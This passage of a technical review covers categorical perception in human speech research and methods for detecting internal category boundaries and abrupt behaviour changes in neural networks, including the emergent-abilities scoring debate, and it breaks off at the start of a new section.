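# Sharp internal category boundaries and abrupt behaviour changes in neural networks

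## Categorical perception in people, and the question it raises for neural networks

Categorical perception is the tendency to perceive a smoothly varying stimulus as one thing up to a point and as another beyond it, and to tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of that point. In a rainbow, for example, the wavelength of light changes gradually from one edge to the other, yet people tend to see about seven bands. Psychologists established the effect with speech sounds in the 1950s, but they still disagree about how much of it comes from perception and how much from the way they test for it. The question takes a new form in artificial neural networks, because researchers can look inside a network while they change its input in small steps.

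The classic experiment came from Haskins Laboratories, an American centre for speech research. Its Pattern Playback machine turned pictures of sound patterns back into sound. According to *Legacy*, the institution's own history, Alvin Liberman and his co-workers used it to find the acoustic details by which listeners recognise consonants and vowels. One such detail is the second-formant transition. A formant is a band of frequencies that the throat and mouth reinforce. At the start of a syllable, the second-lowest band glides quickly to the level it holds during the vowel. Roughly, listeners hear a rising glide as b, a slightly falling one as d and a sharply falling one as g.

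In 1957 Liberman and three colleagues asked whether listeners are better at telling apart sounds on opposite sides of a phoneme boundary than equally different sounds within one phoneme. (A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another, as b and d do in "bad" and "dad".) They made 14 syllables, changing the glide in equal steps from a clear "be" through "de" to a clear "ge". A series that runs in small, even steps from a clear member of one category to a clear member of another is called a continuum.

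Listeners did two tasks with the syllables. In the identification task, they heard one syllable at a time and named its consonant. An identification curve plots the share of responses naming one category along the continuum, and the category boundary is the point where listeners are equally likely to name either of two categories. *Categorical perception*, a review by Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), reproduces the results. "B" answers gave way quickly to "d" answers at around the fourth syllable, and "d" gave way to "g" at around the ninth and tenth. The discrimination task measures how well people tell stimuli apart, regardless of what they call them. In this version, called the ABX task, listeners heard a syllable A, a different syllable B, and then X, which repeated one of the two, and said which one it matched. A and B were one, two or three steps apart on the continuum. Accuracy rose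 with the distance, but at every distance it peaked near the category boundaries.

### Predicting discrimination from names

Liberman and colleagues had an extreme explanation for the peaks, and they stated it precisely enough to test. Suppose that a listener keeps nothing of a sound except its name. On each ABX trial the listener silently names A, then B, then X. If A and B received different names, the listener picks whichever one shares its name with X. If they received the same name, the listener guesses. For two categories, let p1 be the probability that the listener gives the first stimulus a certain name, and p2 the probability that the second gets that same name. The predicted share of correct answers is then

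P(correct) = ½[1 + (p1 − p2)²]

If listeners call two neighbouring syllables on either side of a boundary "b" 0.9 and 0.1 of the time, the difference is 0.8, its square is 0.64, and the rule gives 0.82. Working through the steps gives the same figure. With probability 0.81, the listener names both A and B in the usual way and then answers correctly 0.9 of the time. With probability 0.01, both names are reversed and the answer is right only 0.1 of the time. In the remaining 0.18 of trials, A and B get the same name and a guess is right half the time. The sum is 0.729 + 0.001 + 0.09, or 0.82. Two syllables well inside the b category may also be exactly one step apart, but if listeners call them "b" 0.95 and 0.90 of the time, the squared difference is 0.0025 and the prediction is 0.501, which is almost exactly chance.

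Measured discrimination peaks in about the places the rule predicts, but it is almost always better than predicted, because listeners can hear differences between sounds they give the same name. In the late 1960s Fujisaki and Kawashima proposed amending the rule so that a listener who gives A and B the same name consults a fading memory of the sounds before guessing. This fits Goldstone and Hendrickson's report that names alone predict discrimination better when listeners have to remember the sounds for longer. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* (2021) describes this pairing of a continuous and a categorical mode as a compromise with long empirical support, and notes that the classic pattern appears more reliably for consonants than for vowels.

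The percentage of correct answers mixes how well a listener hears with how the listener likes to answer. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made under noise, separates the two. It assumes that each playing of a syllable produces a slightly noisy impression somewhere on a scale from b-like to d-like. Many playings of one syllable form a bell curve of impressions, and a second syllable forms another bell curve further along. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the cut-off beyond which the listener answers "d". With a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the peaks, the listener names each syllable correctly 84 per cent of the time. If the criterion then moves one standard deviation toward the b peak, the listener hears just as well but is readier to say "d", and so catches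 98 per cent of the d syllables but also calls half of the b syllables "d".

In 1977 Macmillan, Kaplan and Creelman used these measures to redefine categorical perception as equality between the d′ calculated from naming and the d′ calculated from discrimination. Their definition does not require a peak in discrimination, but most researchers have kept that requirement. This report does too, and uses the term to mean an abrupt identification curve together with better discrimination across the category boundary than within a category.

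A third sign is warping, a distortion of the distances between stimuli inside the perceiver. These distances seem to stretch near the category boundary, shrink within the categories, or both. Harnad (1987), in *Psychophysical and cognitive aspects of categorical perception*, points out that two shades of green look more like each other than either looks like a yellow that may be no further away in wavelength. In people, researchers have to infer warping from similarity judgements, errors or brain recordings.

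The effect also occurs outside speech, for example with colours. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe it in series of photographs in which one face gradually turns into another, and report that it is stronger when the faces at the two ends are familiar. Burns and Ward found it for differences in musical pitch among expert musicians but not among novices.

### The dispute over the human evidence

On a strong reading, the 1957 results show that listeners discard acoustic detail early and perceive only the category. McMurray (2022) rejects that reading in *The myth of categorical perception*. He argues that the phenomenon is an artefact of the tasks, that the ear and brain encode sound in a largely continuous way, and that fifty years of experiments offer little strong evidence for any form of the effect.

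In an ABX trial, listeners must remember two sounds while hearing a third, and the memory of a sound fades faster than the memory of its name. They may therefore rely on names because of the task, even if perception kept every detail. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) brings together the tests of this idea. Schouten and colleagues gave listeners the same speech sounds in several discrimination tasks, and listeners discriminated better within categories when the task required less memory. In the least demanding task, they discriminated well everywhere, and their performance was unrelated to the category boundary. Roberson and colleagues (2009) removed the memory load entirely for colours by showing the samples side by side, and the peak in discrimination at the category boundary disappeared.

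Apfelbaum and colleagues also conclude that we cannot infer anything certain about how listeners encode sounds from the steepness of an identification curve. In the usual identification task, the listener must press one of two buttons and cannot report that a sound was "mostly b". Suppose a sound strikes a listener as 60 per cent b-like. If the listener always chooses the better match, the answer is "b" on every trial, and the identification curve becomes a step even though nothing before the button press was abrupt. A second listener with the same impression may answer "b" on 60 per cent of trials and "p" on the rest, which produces a gentle slope. A listener with a sharp inner boundary but noisy hearing can also produce a gentle slope, by sometimes mistaking a sound near the boundary for one on the far side.

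Noise can make perception look graded. Younger children, for example, produce shallower identification curves than older ones. McMurray and colleagues tracked children's eye movements in 2018 and found that the younger ones were less sensitive to differences within a category, so their shallow curves came from noise. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (2025) describes a way to separate noise from graded perception. Listeners mark a point on a line between the two sounds, so a steady judgement of "somewhere in between" looks different from a scatter of contradictory ones.

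Eye movements also give the critics their most direct evidence from adults. In *Gradient effects of within-category phonetic variation on lexical access*, McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin (2002) played words that varied in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. This delay is short for b and longer for p, with a boundary near 20 milliseconds. Listeners chose the picture that matched the word while a camera tracked their gaze. The closer a sound was to the boundary, the more they looked at the competing picture. *Moving away from deficiency models* (2022) reports that people who went on to click on the picture of a beach still glanced at the peach more often after a delay of 10 milliseconds than after a delay of 0, although both sounds are b. Comparing only trials with the same final choice excludes those on which the listener simply heard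 the wrong word. Brain recordings also show sensitivity to differences within a category. About 100 milliseconds after a sound begins, the response follows the acoustics regardless of category, and Sarrett and colleagues could still detect the continuous detail as late as 900 milliseconds.

These results show that listeners do not discard the detail. They count less against a more modest claim, which many defenders had adopted long before. Harnad's definition requires only that listeners detect smaller differences across a boundary than within a category. He cites Pastore's view that this "boundary effect" is the hallmark of the phenomenon, and that listeners need not be totally deaf to differences inside the categories. Harnad compares the perceiver to a digital watch that displays whole seconds but keeps time more finely inside. If such a device had to judge which of two nearly simultaneous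 events came first, it would make fewer errors when the display changed between them, because it could then use the displayed second as well as its inner mechanism. Listeners can therefore retain fine detail and still show a boundary effect, so evidence that they retain detail is not evidence against the effect.

Defenders can also point to listeners who have no names for the sounds. Four-month-old infants are more sensitive to acoustic differences in the same regions of a continuum as adults are. In 1978 Kuhl and Miller trained four chinchillas to respond differently to the two ends of a voice-onset-time continuum, at 0 and 80 milliseconds, and then tested them on the sounds in between. The animals' boundaries did not differ significantly from those of human listeners, though their identification curves were slightly less steep. Later attempts to repeat work of this kind have run into difficulties.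 If the results hold, they suggest that mammalian hearing is naturally uneven and that languages may have placed their boundaries where it was already sharp. The peak would then be real, but categories would not be its cause.

The important evidence for a comparison with trained networks is therefore about learning, and the clearest comes from Goldstone's experiment with squares. He made 16 squares by combining four sizes with four levels of brightness. Some participants learned to sort them into two groups by brightness, others by size. Participants then judged whether pairs of neighbouring squares were exactly the same. People who had sorted by brightness became better at noticing differences in brightness than people who had sorted by size or had received no training, and they improved most for the pair that straddled the boundary they had learned. Everyone saw the same squares, so natural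 unevenness cannot explain the difference between the groups. Silent naming cannot explain all of it either, because accuracy also rose for pairs within a category, which share a name. Livingston and colleagues, who used drawings that resembled biological cells, mostly found the other half of warping, in which members of one category become harder to tell apart after training.

The extra gain at the boundary is harder to interpret, since the participants had just learned labels for the two sides. Winawer and colleagues found that people distinguish two colours faster when their language gives the colours different names, and that this advantage disappears if they must perform a verbal task at the same time, but not a spatial one. In that case at least, the label seems to act during the judgement without changing how colour is encoded. The evidence from training studies is also mixed. Lane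 reported in 1965 that he had produced categorical perception in the laboratory by training alone, but Siegel and Siegel (1977) note that later studies failed to replicate his result. Goldstone has also conceded part of the methodological point, arguing with Dubova in *The Influences of Category Learning on Perceptual Reconstructions* (2021) that the common experimental designs cannot distinguish between the ways learning might change perception.

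Neither side's strongest position fits all of this evidence. People retain far more detail than the 1957 rule allows, and some of the abruptness in the classic results comes from memory load and forced choices. But learning a category can change how well people discriminate, at least in some laboratory settings. *A unified account of categorical effects in phonetic perception* (Kronrod, Coppess and Feldman, 2016) treats these effects as a matter of degree. In its model, a listener infers what the speaker meant to say from both the sound itself and knowledge of the categories. This one process reproduces both the strong effects in consonants and the almost continuous perception of vowels.

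### What changes when the perceiver is a network

Much of the dispute about categorical perception in people is over what happens between hearing a sound and pressing a button to respond, which experimenters can measure only indirectly. In a neural network, they can measure every intermediate step.

A neural network converts its input, such as a sound, picture or text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest case, a layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's hidden state, its representation of the input, which is passed to the next layer. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A hidden state with a thousand numbers is a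 point in a thousand-dimensional space, so the distance between two inputs can be measured at a given layer. Warping in a network means that distances between hidden states stretch near a category boundary, shrink within the categories, or both.

The last step is the readout. From the final hidden state it computes one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. It converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and it chooses an answer, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the first depends only on z, its logit minus the other's:

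p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This formula alone can produce an abrupt curve. Suppose z rises by exactly one at each step along a continuum of eleven inputs, from −5 to 5. The probability of the first answer is 0.007 for the first input and only 0.12 for the fourth. It then climbs through 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 to 0.88 at the eighth, and ends at 0.993. A network that always gives the more probable answer turns this curve into a step, with one answer for the first five inputs and the other for the last five. The hidden states may still have moved by equal amounts throughout. This network is like the listener with the 60 per cent b-like sound, while a network that draws its answers at random corresponds to the listener who says "b" on 60 per cent of trials.

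An abrupt identification curve is as ambiguous in a network as in a person, but in a network we can resolve the ambiguity by comparing the distances between the hidden states of neighbouring inputs with the readout's answers. Small simulated networks have reproduced human-like identification and discrimination curves since 1977, with no ear, vocal tract or language, which gives good reason to expect warping at least sometimes. Whether large modern networks do the same and whether their internal boundaries account for sudden changes in behaviour are separate questions. For instance, a small edit to a request can turn a language model's answer into a refusal, which might reflect a stretched region of hidden states or merely a choice between two nearly equal logits.

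The jumps discussed here occur across a series of inputs to one trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Researchers also describe sudden changes when a network acquires a skill abruptly during training, or when a larger model passes a test that smaller ones failed. Those cases are a separate subject because they compare networks with different weights.

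## How to measure a category boundary inside a model

To find a category boundary in a network, researchers follow much the same procedure that Liberman's group used with listeners. They build a continuum of stimuli, feed them to the network one at a time and record the answers. They also save each layer's hidden state, which was not possible with listeners, and measure how far it moves from one stimulus to the next. Finally, they repeat the procedure on controls where no boundary should appear. Much of the work is ruling out false boundaries, which can come from uneven stimuli, the distance measure or the readout.

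### Building the continuum

Blending a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog reveals little about how a network separates the two categories. In a blend, each pixel takes 90 per cent of its value from the first picture and 10 per cent from the second, then 80 and 20, and so on. The halfway picture looks like a faint cat on top of a faint dog, not an animal midway between the two, and ordinary photographs of the kind used to train the network contain nothing like it. For this reason, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, rejected blending and looked for methods that keep every intermediate image plausible.

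For handwritten digits they used an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a code and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that code. To turn a 4 into a 9, they encoded both images, moved in equal steps from one code to the other, and decoded every point on the way. The resulting continuum of images can pass through a third digit, so of the 4,500 continua they made, they kept only those where the tested network's probabilities for the two end digits always added up to more than 0.95 and the boundary was not too close to an end. Their averages therefore cover only the 1,650 continua that remained, a little over a third of the total, selected partly by the network's own outputs.

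The cat and dog images came from an existing image generator, which Miyato and colleagues had trained on a different collection of photographs from the one used to train the tested network. The images formed a circle running from one dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. Two segments of the circle cross the category boundary and two stay within a category, so changes between categories can be compared with changes within them under otherwise similar conditions.

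Mixing two recordings fails in the same way as mixing two photographs, because the listener hears two voices at once. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, made 11-step series from "lih" to "rih" with a program that separates speech into components such as pitch and the overall shape of the sound spectrum, interpolates each component, and recombines them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Sylber*, interpolated the movements of the vocal tract. They estimated these movements from recordings of rhyming words such as "ball" and "mall", took 51 evenly spaced points between the two words in each pair, and converted each point back into sound. They adjusted the ends by hand until the perceived change fell near the middle. A switch at the midpoint of such a series is therefore weak evidence that a model shares the human boundary, since a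 model that followed the movements evenly would switch there too.

Numbers have intermediate forms, which written words rarely do. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) gave language models the numbers from 4 to 20, which go from one digit to two at 10, and thirteen numbers from 70 to 130, which go from two digits to three at 100. The numbers appeared in ordinary sentences, such as one reporting how many cases someone had observed. Cacioli averaged the hidden states for each number over four sentences to reduce the effect of any one sentence's wording.

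Equal steps in an image generator's code or in a vocal tract may not change the network's input by equal amounts. If one step changes the input far more than neighbouring steps, the hidden states will probably jump there too, and the jump can be mistaken for a category boundary. To check for this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the pixel distance between neighbouring images next to the distance between their hidden states. In their cat and dog series, the largest pixel change came from a tongue sticking out of a dog's mouth, and it was reflected in the early layers but not in the deepest ones. Pixel distance is a crude check, however, because an image generator is also a trained network and may switch quickly from cat-like to dog-like features that cover few pixels.

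The steps between numbers are uneven by design. Going from 9 to 10 adds a character exactly where the category changes, and Cacioli wanted to find out whether that kind of break is enough to produce warping. The steps also shrink in proportion, since 5 is 25 per cent more than 4 but 10 is only 11 per cent more than 9. Cacioli's earlier work had found that language models represent the size of numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so without a boundary the distance between neighbours should fall steadily along the series. Any extra distance between 9 and 10 has to be judged against that decline.

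### Recording the answers

An image classifier gives a probability for each category, and these probabilities can be plotted directly as the identification curve. Other models need an extra step to produce a choice between two categories. The speech recogniser that de Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested outputs letters, so they took the highest probability it gave to L and to R during the target sound and counted the larger one as its choice. At some steps, the model gave a third letter a higher probability than either. A forced choice hides this, just as it prevents a human listener from answering "neither".

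Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the list. Cacioli corrected for this by asking each question, such as whether a number has one digit or two, with the options in both orders and averaging the results. If a model picks option A with probability 0.9 whatever the number is, "two digits" gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so the average is 0.5 for every number. With only one order, the bias would look like a confident answer.

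To summarise an identification curve, researchers fit an S-shaped function, a sigmoid, to it:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the position on the continuum, m is the midpoint, where the category boundary lies, and s is the slope. The curve climbs from 0.12 to 0.88 over a distance of 4/s. On a series of whole numbers, this climb takes four steps when the slope is 1, but only two thirds of a step when the slope is 6. The exact value of such a steep slope means little, because no stimulus falls inside the climb and a much steeper curve would fit almost as well. One can add intermediate stimuli to a continuum of images or sounds, but not to a series of consecutive whole numbers.

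### Comparing the hidden states

The usual measure of movement inside the network is the neural distance. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of two stimuli at the same layer, then

D = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

The dot product h₁ · h₂ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |h| is the length of h drawn as an arrow from the origin. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so D is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal chose D because it can be compared between layers of different sizes. They computed it for every pair of neighbours, shifted the continua so that their boundaries lined up, and averaged the values. A peak at the boundary with low values on both sides indicates warping.

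Cosine distance can peak even when hidden states are evenly spaced. For example, the hidden states (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) lie on a straight line, one unit apart. The cosine distance is 0.29 between the first two but 0.05 between the last two, because the angle changes fastest where the line passes closest to the origin. If the category boundary lies there, even movement will look like warping. Computing the straight-line distance as well guards against this error. Cacioli did so, and both measures led to the same conclusion.

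Neural distance is also only a stand-in for discrimination. A network without internal noise produces the same hidden state every time it receives the same input, so in principle even a tiny difference between hidden states is enough to tell two stimuli apart. A larger distance makes them easier to tell apart only if some noise or imprecision enters later, about equally all along the continuum. Testing discrimination through the model's answers works poorly when the model is nearly always right. Cacioli asked models which of two numbers was larger, having decided in advance not to use d′ if accuracy reached 99 per cent or fell to chance. The four models that could do the task made almost no errors, so the only measure left was the gap between the logits of the two answers.

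Another method is to compare each stimulus with the two ends of the continuum rather than with its neighbours. Cho and colleagues used these similarities to calculate the probability of matching each stimulus to the wrong end, and called the average the Discriminability Index. A perfectly categorical model scores 0. In a model that changes evenly, the probability of a wrong match rises from 0 at each end to 0.5 in the middle, so the model scores 0.25. Random matching scores 0.5.

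Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's categoricality index does not need a continuum. For each layer, they drew 1,000 pairs of images from the same category and 1,000 from different categories, all from outside the training set, and computed the neural distance within each pair. The index compares the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any distance, between the proportions of same-category and different-category pairs that lie within that distance. If 90 per cent of same-category pairs and 20 per cent of different-category pairs lie within a distance of 0.3, the difference there is 0.7. The statistic is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. An earlier index by Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average distances, so it could not distinguish two tight, separate sets from two broad, overlapping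 ones with the same averages. The categoricality index is useful for networks with hundreds of categories, but it measures how well the categories separate overall and cannot show where the boundary lies or whether distances stretch there.

Cacioli used representational similarity analysis, which compares a table of the neural distances between all pairs of stimuli at one layer with tables, or templates, predicted by different hypotheses. The 17 numbers from 4 to 20 form 136 pairs. In the graded template, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The graded-plus-boundary template adds 1 to that distance when one number is below 10 and the other is 10 or above. With natural logarithms, the graded template puts 9 at a distance of 0.11 from 10 and 0.81 from 4. Adding the boundary raises the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.11, so 9 is then further from 10 than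 from 4.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. The largest difference between two numbers on the same side of the boundary is 0.81, so adding 1 to the pairs that cross it ranks all of them as farther apart than any same-side pair. This makes the boundary template more extreme than it looks. However, a better fit cannot come from extra flexibility, because Cacioli fixed the added amount in advance.

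The 136 distances are not independent, since each number takes part in 16 of them. A Mantel test allows for this by shuffling the labels of the numbers, here 10,000 times, and counting how often a shuffled table matches the template as well as the real one does. It tests whether a template matches the distances at all, not whether it matches them better than the other template. To isolate the boundary's effect, Cacioli also fitted a regression that first predicted the distances from the logarithms, then added a variable equal to 1 for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. The extra variation explained by this variable is attributed to the boundary. The F-test for its significance treats the pairs as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

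### Controls

The most general control is an untrained network with the same layers but random weights. A peak that also appears in this network must come from the stimuli or the architecture. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema added a model trained on non-speech recordings, which separates the effect of learning speech from that of learning about sound in general.

A second check is to look for a boundary where none should exist. For images, the dog-to-dog and cat-to-cat legs of the circular continuum provide this check. For numbers, Cacioli placed the supposed boundary at 15 in a series from 11 to 19 and at 150 in a series from 130 to 170. These controls matter because a template that splits a series into a lower and an upper half may fit reasonably well even when the hidden states change smoothly.

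Other controls separate possible causes. Temperatures have a familiar division between cold and hot, which Cacioli put at about 22 °C, but "21" and "23" both have two digits. If a learned category is enough to warp the hidden states, the effect should appear there too. The test is imperfect because the series ran from −20 to 100 °C and so also contained a change of format, from negative to positive numbers. Cacioli also replaced the numbers with made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket", and either told the model their order or left it out. This shows how much effect an order can have without digits.

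A peak that passes all these checks may still not affect the network's answer. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and measuring how the output changes. In one model, Cacioli found the direction that best separated the numbers below 10 from the rest and added a vector along it at a chosen layer, a technique called steering. For comparison, Cacioli also added ten random vectors of the same length to see how much any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

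### How an even representation gives an abrupt answer

The commonest trap is to read warping off the answers, although the readout can make a curve abrupt by itself. How abrupt depends on the readout's weights. Let a network's hidden state be a single number equal to the stimulus x, and let the readout multiply it by a constant k, so that z, the first answer's logit minus the second's, equals kx. Two networks that differ only in k answer as follows:

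| Stimulus and hidden state (x) | Probability of first answer, k = 2 | Probability of first answer, k = 20 | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.002 | second |
| −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | second |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | first |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.998 | first |

The hidden states in both networks are identical and move by 0.2 at every step. One identification curve is nevertheless shallow and the other steep, and the top choice flips at x = 0 in both. An abrupt answer therefore does not show an abrupt representation. (Cosine distance would mislead badly here. Between single numbers it is 0 when they have the same sign and 2 when they have opposite signs.)

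A user can produce this difference in a language model without changing its weights by adjusting the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before they become probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as raising k from 2 to 20, but the hidden states for a given input do not change.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the hidden states for the same four stimuli are −1.00, −0.76, 0.76 and 1.00, and the readout multiplies them by only 0.4. The middle step is now more than six times as long as the outer ones, so the warping is strong. Yet the probabilities are 0.40, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.60, and an observer who saw only these would have little reason to suspect a sharp boundary inside the model.

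Researchers often study an inner layer by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from that layer's hidden states. A steep curve from a probe is no better evidence of warping than one from the network's own readout, because large weights can make either curve steep. Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema trained probes to tell l from r on 4,000 recorded words. The probes were 90 to 99 per cent accurate on trained audio models, but they were also 62 to 71 per cent accurate on untrained ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

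### The same trap in test scores

A similar argument arose over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. That debate compares different networks rather than different inputs to one network, but again a sharp rule may make a smooth change look abrupt. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored.

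Schaeffer and colleagues start from the probability p that a model gets one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right, and assume that p rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all of them are correct, and if errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p^L. For a five-token answer, values of p of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 give scores of 0.03, 0.17, 0.59 and 0.95. The first two models look nearly incapable and the last looks nearly perfect, while the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

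Multiple-choice tests have a sharp scoring rule even for one-token answers, because a model earns the point once the correct option becomes its most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even when a score grows with the logarithm of a model's size, without any jump, the statement "the score exceeds the threshold" changes abruptly from false to true.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted how many tokens needed changing to correct the same answers, ability improved steadily. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring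 rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced a sudden jump in a network that reconstructs images by counting how many images had an error below a chosen cut-off, though the error itself fell smoothly. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, but not that language models cannot have such abilities.

Later work largely accepts that point but finds jumps that the point does not cover. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where performance still jumps when it is scored continuously. It also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the formula's threshold, although most people would call the last step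 a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed near 25 per cent until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability the models assigned to the correct option began to rise at the same point. This is good evidence that improvement starts suddenly at a threshold, but weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the improvement after that point was gradual.

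Part of the disagreement may come from testing only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, starting from hundreds of different random weights. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the model's largest loss on any token of the answer. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. A series with one model of each size can therefore jump from failure to success even when the chance of success changes smoothly.

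Sudden changes also occur during a single model's training, and the choice of measure matters there too. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models simple sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer broke the pattern. One model got 81 per cent right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers showed comparable swings, so right-or-wrong scoring can't be the whole explanation. But the readout that turns logits into probabilities can sharpen a modest change in the logits. A difference of log-probabilities avoids this. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) used this measure to compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For most grammatical rules, the difference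 rose during the same stretch of training as accuracy.

The more convincing evidence comes from changing the inside of the model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Between the same two versions, several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses, changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the earlier version, it recovered most of the improvement. A scoring rule cannot explain that result, because the researchers measured the earlier version in the same way before and after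 the copying and changed only its internal processing. Nobody has done such a test for most reported jumps, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, treats it as an open question which jumps reflect real internal changes.

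## Why learning to classify stretches the space near a boundary

Simulations going back to the 1970s suggest that warping is a regular result of learning to classify rather than a peculiarity of a few networks. A theory of how much information a noisy network can carry explains why the stretching appears near the boundary, although its assumptions don't hold for every network.

### Networks that first copied and then sorted

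The simplest way to show that learning categories changes the distances between a network's hidden states is to measure those distances before and after it learns them. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) did this in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, using eight "lines" of different lengths, each presented as a list of eight numbers. They first trained a network with one small hidden layer to reproduce each list at its output, a task that keeps the hidden states of different lines apart but involves no categories, and measured the straight-line distance between every pair of hidden states. They then trained the same network to label lines 1 to 4 "short" and lines 5 to 8 "long" while still reproducing the lists, and measured the distances again.

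With all six ways of writing the lines as numbers, lines with the same label had moved closer together and lines with different labels had moved apart. In the "place" code, line 4 was 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, and in the "thermometer" code it was 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. The other four codes were blurred or edge-sharpened versions of these. The place code gives the clearest evidence because it makes every pair of lines equally different, and after the copying stage all the distances between hidden states were equal too. The stretching between lines 4 and 5 must therefore have come from the labels.

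Harnad and colleagues then tested other explanations for the effect. It persisted with a larger hidden layer of 12 units, so it did not come only from squeezing eight numbers through a few hidden units. It was also present, though smaller, when the network first sorted the lines successfully, so training long after that point was not its only cause. But the effect was much weaker, and did not appear with every code, when they compared networks that had only copied with separate networks that had both copied and sorted. Differences in the networks' random starting weights may have hidden it, but some of the original effect may also depend on using one network for both stages.

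The follow-up, *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1995), used twelve lines in three categories, so that the middle category had a boundary on each side. The result was much the same, and the researchers attributed it to how the network's hidden states move during learning. In networks with three hidden units, each taking a value between 0 and 1, every hidden state is a point in a cube. While the network learns to copy its input, the points spread out, often until they are as far apart as the cube allows. When the network then learns to sort the lines, the categories must be separable by flat planes, because the readout can only divide the cube that way. If they aren't yet separable, some points must move toward their own category and away from the others.

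Training also pushes inputs away from the planes, most strongly near them, because it changes the weights more for inputs that still cause error than for inputs the network already classifies with confidence. Cross-entropy, the error measure most classifiers use today, is minus the logarithm of p, the probability the network gives to the correct category. If z is the correct category's logit minus the other's, the slope of the error with respect to z has size 1 − p. This is 0.50 on the boundary, where z = 0, but 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.02 at z = 4, so the push fades roughly exponentially with distance. Harnad and colleagues describe the same pattern in their networks as a repulsive force at the category boundary.

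The warping spreads to new stimuli only if the input code makes them resemble the trained ones. In one test, the network learned labels only for the lines at the ends of each category. It also sorted the lines in between correctly with the blurred thermometer code, but not with the place code, in which line 2 has nothing in common with line 1 or line 4.

### Many mechanisms, one pair of curves

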